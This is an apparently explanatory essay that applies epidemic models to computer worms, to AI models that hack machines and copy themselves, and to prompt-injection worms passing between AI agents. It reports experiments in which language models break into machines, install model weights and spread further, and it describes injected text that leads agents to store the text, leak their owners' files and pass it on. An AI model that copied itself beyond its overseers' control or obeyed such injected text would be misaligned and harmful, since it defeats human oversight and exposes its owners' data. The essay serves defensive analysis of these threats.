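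Delaying a hub's updates is less disruptive than closing the hub. Since July 2026, GitHub's automatic update tool has waited until a new version is three days old before proposing it, except for security fixes. If someone detects and removes a poisoned version within those three days, it never reaches the projects that rely on the tool. The newest version of npm also turns off installation scripts by default. Both measures lower T on the links leading out of a hub, so they help even when the hub has been compromised.

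Cleaning a hub can fail if its neighbors reinfect it. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) describes companies that had published poisoned packages and also used them internally, so bringing a rebuilt system back online could restart the infection. The security firm Sygnia, which handled such cases, advised rebuilding the whole production process from trusted sources.

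Finally, defenders may not know where the hubs are. A build server, which turns source code into finished software, can look like any other machine on a map of network connections, but its credentials may give access to a company's source code, cloud accounts and live systems. In the two-class network, if the map misses one hub in five, R is still 1.5 after defenders harden every hub they can see.

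## What past computer worms show

In 1991 Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM modeled computers as a random network linked by exchanges of software. A virus could persist only if its birth rate exceeded its death rate, so even an imperfect defense could eliminate it by bringing the birth rate below the death rate. White and colleagues later simulated 100 machines. With a birth rate five times the death rate, the infection climbed to a high plateau (80 machines by the SIS formula). With a birth rate 10 percent below the death rate, it reached a few machines and died out.

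### Viruses inside and outside the office

In *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), Kephart and White report that only a small fraction of known computer viruses had appeared in real incidents, partly because many were below the epidemic threshold.

Successful computer viruses leveled off after infecting such a small share of machines that, in the simplest model, all of them would have to be barely above the epidemic threshold. In *Fighting Computer Viruses*, Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues judged this model inadequate and turned to the small groups in which people mostly shared software. Simulations of such groups reproduced the slow early growth of real viruses. They also leveled off at a lower share of infected machines than the simplest model did, but that share was still higher than the recorded one.

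Records from individual companies are easier to interpret. Kephart and White, in *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?*, counted how many PCs a virus infected each time it entered one of the companies they monitored. While the companies were introducing antivirus software, staff training and central reporting, the average incident involved 3.4 PCs. In 1991, with these measures in place, it involved 1.6. The share of incidents involving more than five PCs fell from 12 percent to 2.5 percent.

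For an infection below the threshold, the mean outbreak size is 1/(1 − R), so these averages correspond to an R of about 0.7 before and 0.4 after. The true values of R were probably somewhat higher, because the averages include viruses that staff caught before they infected any PC.

Over the same period, the Stoned and Joshi viruses became more common in the world at large. The same virus can therefore be above the epidemic threshold in general and below it inside a well-run company.

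When staff at these companies found an infected machine, they also checked the machines it exchanged software with. Kephart and White called this a kill signal and thought it might explain why so few machines were infected. It shortens the infectious period of the machines most likely to be infected, and takes far less work than checking every machine.

### Four fast worms

Worms spread much faster than these viruses, which depended on people to carry disks or share programs. *Addressing the Threat of Internet Worms* (Paxson, 2005) reports that the Morris worm infected 6 to 10 percent of all Internet hosts in 1988. No worm matched that scale for the next 13 years, until Code Red and its successors appeared.

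| Worm | Way in | Machines infected | Speed | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red (2001) | Flaw in Microsoft's web server | Almost 360,000 | 14 hours | A date in its own code |
| Slammer (2003) | Flaw in Microsoft's database server | At least 75,000 | 90% of vulnerable machines in 10 minutes | Network operators blocked the port it used |
| Mirai (2016) | Factory-set passwords | About 600,000 at its peak | 65,000 in the first 20 hours | Nothing has stopped its descendants |
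| WannaCry (2017) | Flaw in Windows file sharing | More than 200,000 | Halted after seven hours | A kill switch in its own code |

Hardening did not end any of these outbreaks at the time. Code Red was programmed to stop spreading on the 20th of each month, and the large outbreak had begun on the 19th. Each copy of WannaCry tried to reach an unregistered web address and quit if it got an answer, so the worm stopped when a security researcher registered the address.

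Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, call this kill switch accidental and estimate WannaCry's damage at about $1 billion. They think worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya, another 2017 worm, could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion with only modest code changes. WannaCry's makers got the hardest part, the exploit, from leaked US National Security Agency tools.

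### Estimating R0 from the speed of growth

Early in an outbreak nearly every vulnerable machine is still susceptible, so the number of infected machines grows at the rate r = β − γ, the infection rate minus the removal rate. Dividing by γ and rearranging gives

R0 = 1 + r × (infectious period)

A worm's exponential growth rate, r, is 0.693 divided by its doubling time. Slammer infections doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, so r was about 0.082 per second, or 294 per hour. If machines stayed infected for an hour on average, R0 was about 295 and the herd immunity threshold was 99.7 percent.

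For Code Red, the infection rate follows from how the worm searched. It tried addresses at random among the roughly 4.3 billion (2^32) that the Internet then had. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), assumed 10 probes a second and 360,000 vulnerable machines, which gives

β = 10 × 360,000/2^32 = 0.00084 per second

or 3.0 infections per hour. With an infectious period of one day, R0 would be 72 and the threshold 98.6 percent.

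The real outbreak suggests a lower rate. The rate of new infections peaks at β × N/4, when half of the N vulnerable machines are infected. Moore and colleagues report a peak of about 2,000 new infections a minute, which implies a β of 1.3 per hour, an R0 of 32 and a threshold of 96.9 percent. At this β, the worm would spread from one machine to 99 percent of the vulnerable machines in 13 hours, close to the 14 hours that Code Red took, whereas at 3.0 per hour it would take less than six hours.

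The infectious period is the weakest part of both estimates. After Code Red, it took 16 days for most machines to be fixed, and thousands still had the flaw after six weeks. If a typical machine had kept infecting others for 16 days instead of one, R0 would have been between 500 and 1,200, and the threshold between 99.8 and 99.9 percent.

R0 is the average number of machines an infected machine would infect if vulnerable machines never ran short, and it determines the coverage needed to prevent an outbreak. Code Red had an R0 of 72, but its infected machines didn't infect 72 others each, because it ran out of vulnerable machines within a day. Over a whole outbreak, the actual average can't exceed one, since each newly infected machine counts only once.

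### A share of the vulnerable machines

These thresholds are percentages of the machines with the flaw, not of all machines. Code Red's 360,000 targets were one address in 12,000. Most computers on the Internet in 2001 were immune because they didn't run the flawed web server, but they don't count toward the 98.6 percent.

With an R0 of 72, defenders could have left about 5,000 of the 360,000 vulnerable machines (1/72) unpatched and still prevented an epidemic. For Slammer, the limit was about 250 of 75,000 machines worldwide (1/295).

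The number of machines that can stay unprotected depends on how many addresses an infected machine tries before it is removed, not on how common the flawed software is. A machine infected with Code Red tried 864,000 addresses a day. With about 5,000 vulnerable machines spread over 4.3 billion addresses, an average of one of those attempts would succeed. If the software had been ten times as common, defenders could still have left only 5,000 machines unpatched, so the required coverage would have risen to 99.9 percent. An attacker who knows more flaws also raises the required coverage, because each flaw adds machines to the vulnerable pool.

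### Trading removal speed for coverage

The infection rates also show how quickly defenders must remove infections at a given coverage v. To keep R below 1, they need

infectious period < 1/(β × (1 − v))

| Hardened share of vulnerable machines | Slammer | Code Red at 3.0 per hour | Code Red at 1.3 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 seconds | 20 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 90% | 2 minutes | 3.3 hours | 7.5 hours |
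| 99% | 20 minutes | 33 hours | 3 days |

Coverage of 90 percent gives defenders ten times as long to react, even though it is below the threshold of 99.7 percent. At 99 percent coverage, an alert technical staff could perhaps have held Code Red below the threshold by hand. No staff could have done the same with Slammer unless they could find and disconnect infected machines all over the world within 20 minutes.

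The limit applies to the mean infectious period, which a few overlooked machines can greatly lengthen. If defenders removed 99 percent of Slammer's infections instantly but left the other 1 percent running for a day, the mean would be more than 14 minutes. R would then be about 70 without hardening and about 7 with 90 percent coverage.

Moore and colleagues argued that the speed of worms invalidated most of the threshold assumptions in earlier work on viruses. Worms infect machines many orders of magnitude faster than disk-borne viruses did, while people still find and clean infections at roughly the same pace. The threshold still exists for worms, but manual cleaning is too slow to reach it.

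### Removal without repair

The deadlines in the table assume that a removed machine stays out of the outbreak, and Mirai's descendants show what happens when it rejoins. Mirai's source code became public in October 2016, and other attackers soon adapted it. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* describes how, in March 2026, the US Justice Department disrupted the servers that controlled several of the resulting botnets (networks of hijacked devices).

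After the takedown, only 9 percent of the Aisuru botnet's reported control servers stayed active, but within four months its reported infrastructure had grown to more than double its earlier size. This count relies on a public list that volunteers contribute to, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Another botnet, Kimwolf, split into more than 20 competing botnets. Nokia's Deepfield team, which took part in the operation, reported that the number of devices joining attacks each day rose from about 1 million to between 8 and 9 million.

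The takedown removed the operators' control of infected devices but didn't make any device harder to infect. The number of Android devices exposing the service that Kimwolf attacks dropped right after the operation but later returned to about its level of a year earlier. Owners often can't fix such devices themselves, because the flaw is in software that came with the chip and only the manufacturer can issue an update. More than 500,000 machines on the Internet still run Boa, a web server whose developers abandoned it in 2005.

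### How fast a quarantine must work

Moore and colleagues divided defenses against worms into three kinds. Prevention reduces the number of vulnerable machines, treatment repairs or cleans machines during an outbreak, and containment blocks traffic between infected and uninfected machines. They expected treatment to come too late, because writing and testing a patch takes days. Containment seemed more promising, since software can detect a worm's traffic without an analysis of the flaw it exploits.

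Researchers tested containment by simulating a worm that sent 10 probes a second in a population of 360,000 vulnerable machines, running each case at least 100 times. Luck in the first few infections made a large difference. After four hours the worm had infected 55 percent of the machines on average, but 80 percent in a run at the 95th percentile. The researchers judged each defense by its 95th-percentile run and called it completely effective if no more than 1 percent of machines in that run were infected after 24 hours.

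They compared two methods, assuming at first that every machine on the Internet took part:

- With address blacklisting, all machines ignore traffic from an address once a detector has identified it as infected.
- With content filtering, all machines block any traffic that contains a signature, a sequence of bytes typical of the worm.

Blacklisting was completely effective if the system reacted in less than 20 minutes, which matches the table above. A blacklisted machine can't infect others, so the reaction time is the infectious period. At 3.0 infections per hour, an infectious period of 20 minutes gives an R of 1.

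Content filtering was effective with a reaction time of up to two hours. The worm spread freely until the filter was ready and then stopped everywhere, because one signature blocks all copies. A filter immunizes all uninfected machines at once, whereas blacklisting removes infected machines one at a time. Filtering would lose this advantage against a worm that rewrote itself so that every copy needed its own signature. An AI that writes a new attack for each target could remove the advantage in the same way.

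Moore and colleagues wrote that with any reaction slower than 20 minutes, the worm would eventually reach every vulnerable machine despite blacklisting. But a reaction time of 30 minutes makes R 1.5, and the final-size equation then gives an outbreak that ends after infecting about 58 percent of the vulnerable machines. With a reaction time of two hours, R is 6 and practically all of them are infected, which agrees with the simulations.

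Faster worms leave much less time to respond. To keep infections to 10 percent against a worm that sent 100 probes a second, blacklisting had to start within 3 minutes and filtering within 18 minutes. At 1,000 probes a second, even filtering had to start within 2 minutes. Slammer spread about as fast as the 1,000-probe worm. It had fewer vulnerable targets, but this was nearly offset by its higher probe rate, which was about 4,700 a second from each infected machine, judging by its doubling time.

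### When only some networks take part

No quarantine would cover the whole Internet, so Moore and colleagues repeated the simulations on a map of 11,582 networks from the day of the Code Red outbreak. They placed 338,652 of the machines that Code Red had infected on this map and assumed the filters took two hours to react.

| Networks that filter | Result after 24 hours |
|---|---|
| 75% of networks, for their own customers' traffic only | More than 25% of vulnerable machines infected |
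| The 20 largest providers, for all traffic they carry | A minority infected |
| The 40 largest providers, for all traffic they carry | Less than 5% infected |

The ten largest providers alone were on about 88 percent of the paths between vulnerable machines, which gave them the same kind of advantage that Hofmeyr and colleagues later found.

But with filters at the 100 largest providers, a faster worm that sent 100 probes a second still infected at least 18 percent of the vulnerable machines, however quickly the filters reacted. Without filters, each infected machine would infect about 30 others an hour at first. The 100 providers covered 98.9 percent of the paths, but the remaining 1.1 percent still allowed about eight infections per machine in a day. Since nobody cleaned machines in the simulation, R stayed well above 1.

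Most of the open paths ran inside a single network, where traffic doesn't pass through the filters at the border. A quarantine between networks therefore also needs a way to find and isolate infected machines within them.

### Alerts from a few machines

Defenders have to detect a worm before they can filter it. Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues described a prototype at IBM in which PCs sent suspicious programs to a central machine. That machine let the virus infect decoy programs and worked out how to recognize and remove it, typically in less than five minutes. Every PC on the network then received the cure. Five minutes would have been quick enough for Code Red, but Slammer, at its initial speed, would have spread from one machine to 75,000 in under two and a half minutes if congestion had not slowed it.

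In 2005 Costa and colleagues proposed a faster and less centralized system in *Vigilante*. Some machines run ordinary software with extra monitoring that detects when incoming data takes control of a program. They then broadcast an alert containing proof that the flaw exists. Any vulnerable machine can check the proof with little computation and then build its own filter.

Because of the proof, machines don't have to trust each other, so an attacker can't shut down legitimate traffic with false alarms. The alert also describes how the attack exploits the flaw, which network traffic alone doesn't reveal, so a filter built from the alert can block versions of the worm whose code looks different.

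A rough calculation shows why a small share of detectors can be enough. If one vulnerable machine in 1,000 is a detector, a randomly scanning worm hits a detector after about 1,000 infections on average, or just over 1 percent of Slammer's 75,000 targets. To keep infections below 10 percent of the targets, the alert would have to reach the other machines and take effect within 25 seconds. If one machine in 100 were a detector, the worm would hit one after about 100 infections, and defenders would have 53 seconds. Ten times as many detectors add only 28 seconds because the worm grows tenfold in little more than three doublings. Once there are a few detectors, speeding up alerts helps more than adding detectors.

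The calculation assumes that the worm can't tell detectors from other machines. If it could avoid them, it might spread much further before the first alert. Such alerts also wouldn't have stopped Mirai, which logged in with valid passwords and didn't need a software flaw.

### Limiting connections instead of protecting hubs

Hardening the hubs, the most connected computers, first does little to stop a worm that tries random addresses. Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues point out in *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses* (2004) that such a worm can reach nearly any computer from any other, at least within a company, so the network it spreads through has no hubs.

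This is consistent with the results on large Internet providers. Many paths run through a provider, so filtering there cuts thousands of links at once, whereas hardening a computer that the worm treats like any other removes only that computer from the worm's reach.

Balthrop and colleagues also measured networks with unequal degrees. Two of them consisted of email users:

| Network | Best-connected users to protect before an epidemic becomes impossible |
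|---|---|
| Address books at a large university | About 10% |
| Messages exchanged in a company department over four months | About 87% |

Balthrop and colleagues thought even 10 percent was probably too high to be practical. The difference between the two networks matters more than either figure, because an email virus can use both, by collecting addresses from the address book or by searching the rest of the machine for them. The attacker therefore partly chooses the network, and a defense designed for one may fail on the other. The researchers expected virus writers to switch to a way of spreading that has no hubs if protecting hubs worked well.

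One recommended defense is throttling, which limits how many new machines a computer can contact in a given time. The worm Nimda tried about 400 new machines per second, while ordinary computers contacted about one new web server per second or fewer. Limiting every computer to one new machine per second would have slowed Nimda by a factor of 400, so that a day's spread would have taken more than a year. Few users would have noticed the limit.

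Moore and colleagues had estimated the benefit of throttling at a factor of ten at most. The two figures are compatible because the benefit depends on the worm's speed. Code Red sent 10 probes a second, so a limit of one new address per second slows it by a factor of ten.

Balthrop and colleagues say that throttling slows infections but doesn't eliminate them, which is true if nobody removes infected machines. If defenders do remove them, throttling also lowers R0. With an infectious period of one hour, a limit of one new address per second would cut Slammer's R0 from 295 to about 0.06, and the worm would die out without any hardening. With an infectious period of one day, the same limit would cut Code Red's R0 only from 72 to about 7, so defenders would still have to harden 86 percent of vulnerable machines. To stop Code Red by limits alone, they would have to cap the total number of addresses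 each machine can contact, as Sellke and colleagues proposed.

Throttling needs high coverage too, because a computer without the limit can infect others at full speed, including throttled ones. If 90 percent of the machines vulnerable to Slammer had been throttled, R would still have been about 30.

The method also works only if an attack looks different from normal use. Slammer and Nimda stood out because they guessed targets at random, which wastes nearly every attempt, so they made many connections. A program that picks its targets well needs few. With an R0 of 2, it may need only 10 attempts a day from each infected computer, fewer than the throttle allows in a minute.

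## What experiments say about an AI that copies itself between machines

An AI that works out how to break into each machine makes far fewer attempts than a worm that guesses addresses, so its spread depends more on how often they succeed. After it arrives, the new copy also needs a machine that can run a language model, or a connection to one. R0 then has four factors:

R0 = attempts per day × chance of takeover × chance that the new copy runs × days before removal

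The first three factors multiply to give the infection rate β, and the fourth is the infectious period. Three experiments published in 2026 give figures for some of the first three factors, but none for the infectious period.

### The experiments

Guan and colleagues released their AI worm 15 times into a simulated company network of 33 machines and let it run for seven days each time. The worm used a freely downloadable language model from 2025 that fits on a single high-end graphics processor. On average, it spread to 20.4 machines, or 62 percent of the network, and took about five days to reach half the machines. The longest chains of copies were seven generations long.

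Palisade Research, an AI safety group, published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* in May 2026. In its experiments, an AI agent had to break into a machine, install a language model there along with the agent's own software and instructions, and start the new agent, which could then attack another machine. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. According to the news site The Decoder, they installed the weights of Qwen, a freely available Chinese model. Their results therefore measure how well they can copy another model rather than themselves.

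In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study for the AI company Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) used much cheaper hardware. They tested whether small models could get themselves running on unfamiliar devices, and whether a model could run on a group of television boxes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes a third test, in which a worm had to spread through eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. No other downloadable model in the test completed every step. Because there were only five trials, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28 to 99 percent.

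### Attempts per day

The worm that Guan and colleagues built made 954 attempts in the 15 runs, or about 64 per run. Judging by how the infections accumulated, each infected machine made very roughly three-quarters of an attempt a day. The pace was slow because each target took hundreds of requests to the language model.

Palisade's agents were much faster. According to The Decoder, a successful copy took about 50 minutes, so an agent that did nothing else and never failed could make 29 a day. But the researchers had told the agents which machines to attack. Palisade also built an online simulator, which gives a theoretical upper limit of 13,000 copies in 12 hours. To reach that limit, the number of copies would have to nearly double every 50 minutes without running short of vulnerable machines.

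The two experiments differ by a factor of about 40 in the first part of the formula, more than in any other part they measured. If a copy really produced another every 50 minutes, defenders would have to remove each copy within 50 minutes on average to hold R at 1.

The rate of spread also changed within a single experiment. In the SIR model, an outbreak grows exponentially at first because each new copy makes its own attempts to spread. Guan and colleagues instead recorded early growth that was roughly linear, at about three machines a day. On average, each infected machine produced a little over one new copy a day on the first day but only about 0.2 on the fifth, when half the network was still uninfected. Copies reserved their targets so that no two attacked the same machine, which may have left some copies idle in such a small network. The easiest targets also fell first. The early rate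 per machine may be a better guide to spread on a large network, where new copies would find plenty of uninfected machines.

### Chance of takeover

Guan and colleagues found that the worm correctly identified a machine's weakness in 82 percent of attempts and gained full control in 44 percent of those cases. Most failures came from errors in the attack code the model wrote, and the researchers expect better models to make fewer of them. Other copies of the worm tried again on hard targets, so it reached 62 percent of machines even though only about a third of its attempts produced a new copy.

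Palisade's success rates cover the whole process, from finding the weakness to a working copy:

| Model | Success rate | Weights it installed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 5–6% | Qwen's |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6–19% | Its own |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | Its own |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | Qwen's |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | Qwen's |

The success rate of Anthropic's models rose from about 5 to 81 percent within a year of Claude Opus 4's release in May 2025. A model's size was a poor guide to its success. Qwen3.6-27B, with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its weights), did better than a Qwen model with 122 billion.

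All these rates are for machines that researchers deliberately made vulnerable. Every target on Guan and colleagues' network had at least one usable flaw. If only one in ten real machines had a flaw that Claude Opus 4.6 could use, and the model couldn't identify those machines in advance, its success rate per machine tried would fall from 81 percent to about 8 percent.

Critics of the Palisade study made this objection and several others. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence described the experiment as a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks. That is fair, but Mirai needed only standard techniques to spread. Watkins worried more about criminals using AI agents than about an AI spreading on its own initiative, but that difference doesn't affect R0.

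Anthropic's network test hardly measured the chance of takeover, because the eight machines had an open port that required no login. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, said on X that the experiment was "engineered to succeed", as Nolan reports. Kurtzer also objected that the researchers' software had launched the AI programs and explicitly told them to spread. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the tests left out some security steps.

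The test's main limitation is that entry required no login. Zhou and Freeman themselves called the result an upper bound on real-world success for that reason, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). The open port is plausible, since the Kimwolf botnet has hijacked very large numbers of Android devices. But R0 depends on the share of devices that are this easy to enter, which can't be estimated from this test.

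### Chance that the new copy runs

Breaking into a machine and getting an AI to run on it are separate problems. In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both with a set of tasks called RepliBench. The models it tested struggled to install themselves on new machines and to keep access to them.

A year later, Guan and colleagues reported that 88 percent of takeovers produced a working copy, but their setup made copying easier in two ways. The researchers had written special installation tools because the model made too many mistakes without them. New copies also didn't need their own language model, since all copies sent their requests to a shared pool of graphics processors. In a separate test with graphics processors attached to the target machines, the worm installed and started its own language model in 22 of 32 attempts (69 percent).

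The shared pool also affects the timing. A worm that began with a single processor might have to wait for answers, so it may take longer than the reported five days to reach half the network. Guan and colleagues don't think the pool raised the share of machines the worm could eventually reach.

Small models have become fairly good at the installation step. Zhou and Freeman report that in Anthropic's tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, the success rate rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. A fixed estimate of the success rate may therefore be too low for an outbreak that has already run for several generations.

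However, these models made too many mistakes to complete the whole process. GLM-5.2 did complete it, but was too large for the machines it spread to. It directed the attack from a separate server while installing a working model on each of the eight machines. If defenders had switched off that server, the spread would have stopped. This dependence on the server is a more serious problem for Anthropic's conclusion than the missing login. If a new copy counts only when it can direct further copying by itself, the eight-machine test produced no new copies, and the third factor was zero.

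### Days before removal

No defender removed any copies in these experiments, so the infectious period never ended and the formula gives no finite R0. The results show how far a worm spreads in a given time on a network where nobody responds.

There is no record of real outbreaks to supplement the experiments. A security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* said that malware has copied itself for decades, but knew of no case in the wild where it used a locally run language model to do so.

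An alert company might find an AI worm quickly. The network that Guan and colleagues built had no antivirus software, active firewalls or intrusion detection. The worm didn't try to hide, partly because the researchers didn't want to build a more dangerous one, and it left regular traces that monitoring software could look for. A worm that takes five days to reach half the network would also give defenders far more time than they had against Slammer.

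The size of the model could also reveal the copying. Palisade's agents moved about 119 gigabytes for each copy, and experts told Live Science that transfers on this scale would look suspicious on a monitored network. The transfer takes 16 minutes at 1 gigabit per second and 13 hours at 20 megabits per second, a plausible upload speed for a home connection.

This objection is strong for a large model on a company network and weaker elsewhere. Zhou and Freeman note that a copy could download its weights from a public site instead of transferring them from the previous machine. Smaller models are also harder to notice. A model with 9 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up only 4.5 gigabytes, about as much as a long film, and most homes have nobody watching for such a download.

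Other features of the worm would make removal harder. If defenders shut down one graphics processor, copies that relied on it switch to another. Surviving copies can also break back into a machine if its owner removed the worm but didn't fix the weakness that let it in. The worm spreads slowly now, but Guan and colleagues expect it to speed up as hardware and models improve. A future attacker could also add the concealment they left out.

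### A worked illustration

The measured rates can show how much depends on removal. The following numbers are an illustration and not an estimate for any real AI. Suppose that each infected machine attacks one machine a day after correctly identifying its weakness. With the rates that Guan and colleagues measured, it produces

1 × 0.44 × 0.88 = 0.39 new copies a day

The table shows the resulting R0 and herd immunity threshold for different times before removal. The last two columns are for an AI that makes ten attempts a day.

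| Mean days before removal | R0 at one attempt a day | Coverage needed | R0 at ten attempts a day | Coverage needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.77 | None | 7.7 | 87% |
| 7 | 2.7 | 63% | 27 | 96% |
| 30 | 11.6 | 91% | 116 | 99.1% |
| 180 | 70 | 98.6% | 697 | 99.9% |

The infection dies out without any added hardening if copies last less than about 2.6 days on average. With a mean life of two days, an introduction infects an average of 4.4 machines, including the first. If copies last 30 days, defenders must harden 91 percent of machines to stop the spread. For an AI that makes ten attempts a day, the threshold falls from 2.6 days to 6.2 hours.

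The success rate used matters much less. Including attempts in which the worm misjudged the weakness, 306 of 954 produced a running copy, or 0.32 per attempt. At one attempt a day and a 30-day life, R0 would be 9.6 instead of 11.6, and the threshold would be 90 percent instead of 91. Even if better models raised the rate to 0.81, Palisade's highest figure, R0 would be 24 and the threshold 96 percent. Defenders could offset that improvement by removing copies after about 14 days instead of 30.

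As with Slammer, a few overlooked machines would be enough to overturn the two-day result. If defenders removed 95 percent of copies after one day but missed the other 5 percent for 60 days, copies would last almost four days on average. At one attempt a day, R0 would then be 1.5, and the infection could spread.

The 91 percent is also a share of all machines, whereas the thresholds for Code Red and Slammer were shares of the machines with a particular flaw. R0 here is for a population like the test network, where every machine has a weakness the AI can use, so machines that are already secure count toward the 91 percent. If the AI chose targets at random and only 8 percent of them had a usable weakness, R would be 11.6 × 0.08, or about 0.93, before defenders hardened anything else.

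That calculation assumes that the AI spends as much time on a secure machine as on a weak one. An AI that could quickly recognize secure machines would skip them and use its daily attempt on a weak one, so hardening would slow it much less. The experiments don't show which case is more realistic, because none of the networks consisted mostly of secure machines. Guan and colleagues say they didn't test whether the worm could find a few weak targets in a well-protected network.

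### Machines with AI chips

The calculation so far treats every computer as a possible host, but most computers can't run a capable language model at a useful speed. On Guan and colleagues' network, 5 of the 33 machines represented computers with a suitable graphics processor. The worm infected the other machines too, but copies there had to send their requests to a machine with a graphics processor. These copies gave the worm more places to attack from but no more capacity to plan attacks.

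Machines with AI chips are therefore the hubs of such an infection, even if they have no more network connections than other machines. If defenders secured every AI chip the worm could reach, infected laptops and printers would still hold its files, but the worm could no longer work out new attacks.

To see what this does to the threshold, count only machines with AI chips as hosts. Suppose that each chip supports one attempt a day, that 44 percent of attempts succeed, that the AI gets its own language model running 69 percent of the time, and that copies last 30 days. If every target had a chip, R0 would be 0.44 × 0.69 × 30, or about 9.1. Now suppose that only one machine in 100 has a chip:

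- If the AI picks targets at random, each chip machine leads to only 0.09 others, and the infection dies out without any added hardening.
- If the AI can find the chip machines and attacks nothing else, R0 is 9.1. Defenders must harden 89 percent of those machines, which is less than 0.9 percent of all machines.

In either case, defenders have to protect few machines, but in the second they must protect nearly all the chip machines. One chip can serve several copies at once, so ten attempts a day are possible. At that rate, the threshold for the second case rises to 99 percent of chip machines, which is still only about 1 percent of all machines.

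The figure of one suitable machine in 100 is an assumption, and the total number of suitable machines is large. Guan and colleagues ran their tests on two Nvidia chips from classes that have shipped in the millions over the past four years. Cloud providers, research centers and ordinary companies use them. Some owners protect their machines well, partly because the chips are expensive, but a university cluster with hundreds of users is hard to secure. An AI that rented its chips would not need to break into any of these machines.

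The most capable AI systems have the fewest possible hosts. Nolan writes that some of them may have more than 5 trillion parameters, which ties them to data centers, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down. A single graphics processor can hold only a much smaller model, but Palisade's best result for a model copying its own weights came from Qwen3.6-27B, which ran on one.

### Small models on cheap devices

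Protecting AI chips would not stop an AI that can run without them. Researchers at Anthropic split Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the whole model, so each ran one piece. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, according to The Dispute Index. That is about 34,000 tokens a day, or perhaps 25,000 words.

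Zhou and Freeman expect an AI of this kind to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days. Even that rate would be hard for the TV boxes to reach. To double in three days, a group of 15 would have to take over five boxes a day and could use only about 6,700 tokens on each. This might be enough for a device that requires no login, but hardly for a target that takes hundreds of requests to the language model, as those in the 33-machine network did.

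A group of boxes is also fragile. If each box lasted 30 days on average before its owner unplugged or reset it, and the owners acted independently, the first of the 15 would drop out after an average of two days. The model would then stop until another box took over the missing piece. An AI could keep spare copies of each piece, but each working copy of the model would then need more boxes.

A slow spread can still have a high herd immunity threshold. Suppose an AI on cheap devices did double every three days and the average device stayed infected for six months, which is plausible for a TV box that nobody maintains. The growth formula used for the worms, R0 = 1 + r × infectious period, gives an R0 of about 43 and a threshold of 97.7 percent. Defenders would have weeks to respond, but they would have to reach the owners of devices that seldom receive updates.

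No small model can yet do all of this. Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters can complete many of the individual steps but make mistakes when they combine them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, one should match GLM-5.2 on the test by the end of 2026, though the researchers call this date a rough estimate, according to The Dispute Index. The devices in the test also had no login, so a small model that good might still fail on devices with even basic protection.

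Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, took the post as a reminder to watch for such capability thresholds. The important one for defenders is the point at which a model that can direct the whole process fits on the devices it infects. Until then, defenders can stop the spread by switching off or securing the larger machines that do the planning. After that, the cheap devices would become hosts themselves, and protecting the chips in the larger machines would no longer be enough.

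## Infections that pass between AI agents

An AI agent, a language model that can use tools and act for its owner, can catch an infection from text alone. For example, a report might contain instructions for any AI assistant to save them, leak its owner's files and repeat the instructions in everything it writes. One employee's assistant reads the report, stores the instructions in its memory and adds them to a memo. A colleague's assistant reads the memo and does the same. In an epidemic model of this spread, the agent is the host, and it recovers when a reset wipes the instructions from its memory and settings.

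Nobody has to install a program on a new machine, because each host already runs a language model. Securing AI chips would therefore not stop this kind of spread, and the formula for R0 loses a factor:

R0 = contacts per day × chance of infection per contact × days before a reset

### Infections per cycle and over a lifetime

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, measured the chance of infection on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal AI agents that has more than 40,000 active installations. They ran 2,250 trials with five language models on an isolated network. A trial succeeded only if the target kept the malicious text, carried out its command after a restart and passed the text on. Success rates ranged from 40 percent for Kimi-K2.5 to 84 percent for Minimax-M2.5.

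Zhang and colleagues then assumed that each infected agent meets five others per cycle. That agent would infect 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 of them in the first case and 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 in the second. Treating these numbers as R0 gives a herd immunity threshold of 50 to 76 percent.

That threshold is far too low, because an infected agent keeps infecting others after the first cycle. In 90 further trials, no infected agent removed the text by itself over five restarts. Zhang and colleagues assumed that owners clean 5 percent of infected agents per cycle, so an infected agent stays infectious for 20 cycles on average. If defenders hardened 76 percent of agents running Minimax-M2.5, each infected agent would still infect one other per cycle, or about 20 before its owner cleaned it.

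R0, and so the threshold, counts infections over the whole infectious period. Zhang and colleagues calculate this lifetime number as

ln(1 + infections per cycle)/(−ln(1 − share cleaned per cycle))

| Measure | New infections | Coverage it implies |
|---|---|---|
| One cycle | 2.0 to 4.2 | 50% to 76% |
| Lifetime, by this formula | 21 to 32 | 95% to 97% |
| Lifetime, 20 cycles at the one-cycle rate | 40 to 84 | 97.5% to 98.8% |

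The formula gives a lower number than a direct count because it counts some of each cycle's infections as coming from agents infected earlier in the same cycle. If each infected agent directly infects 2.0 to 4.2 others per cycle, the last row is correct.

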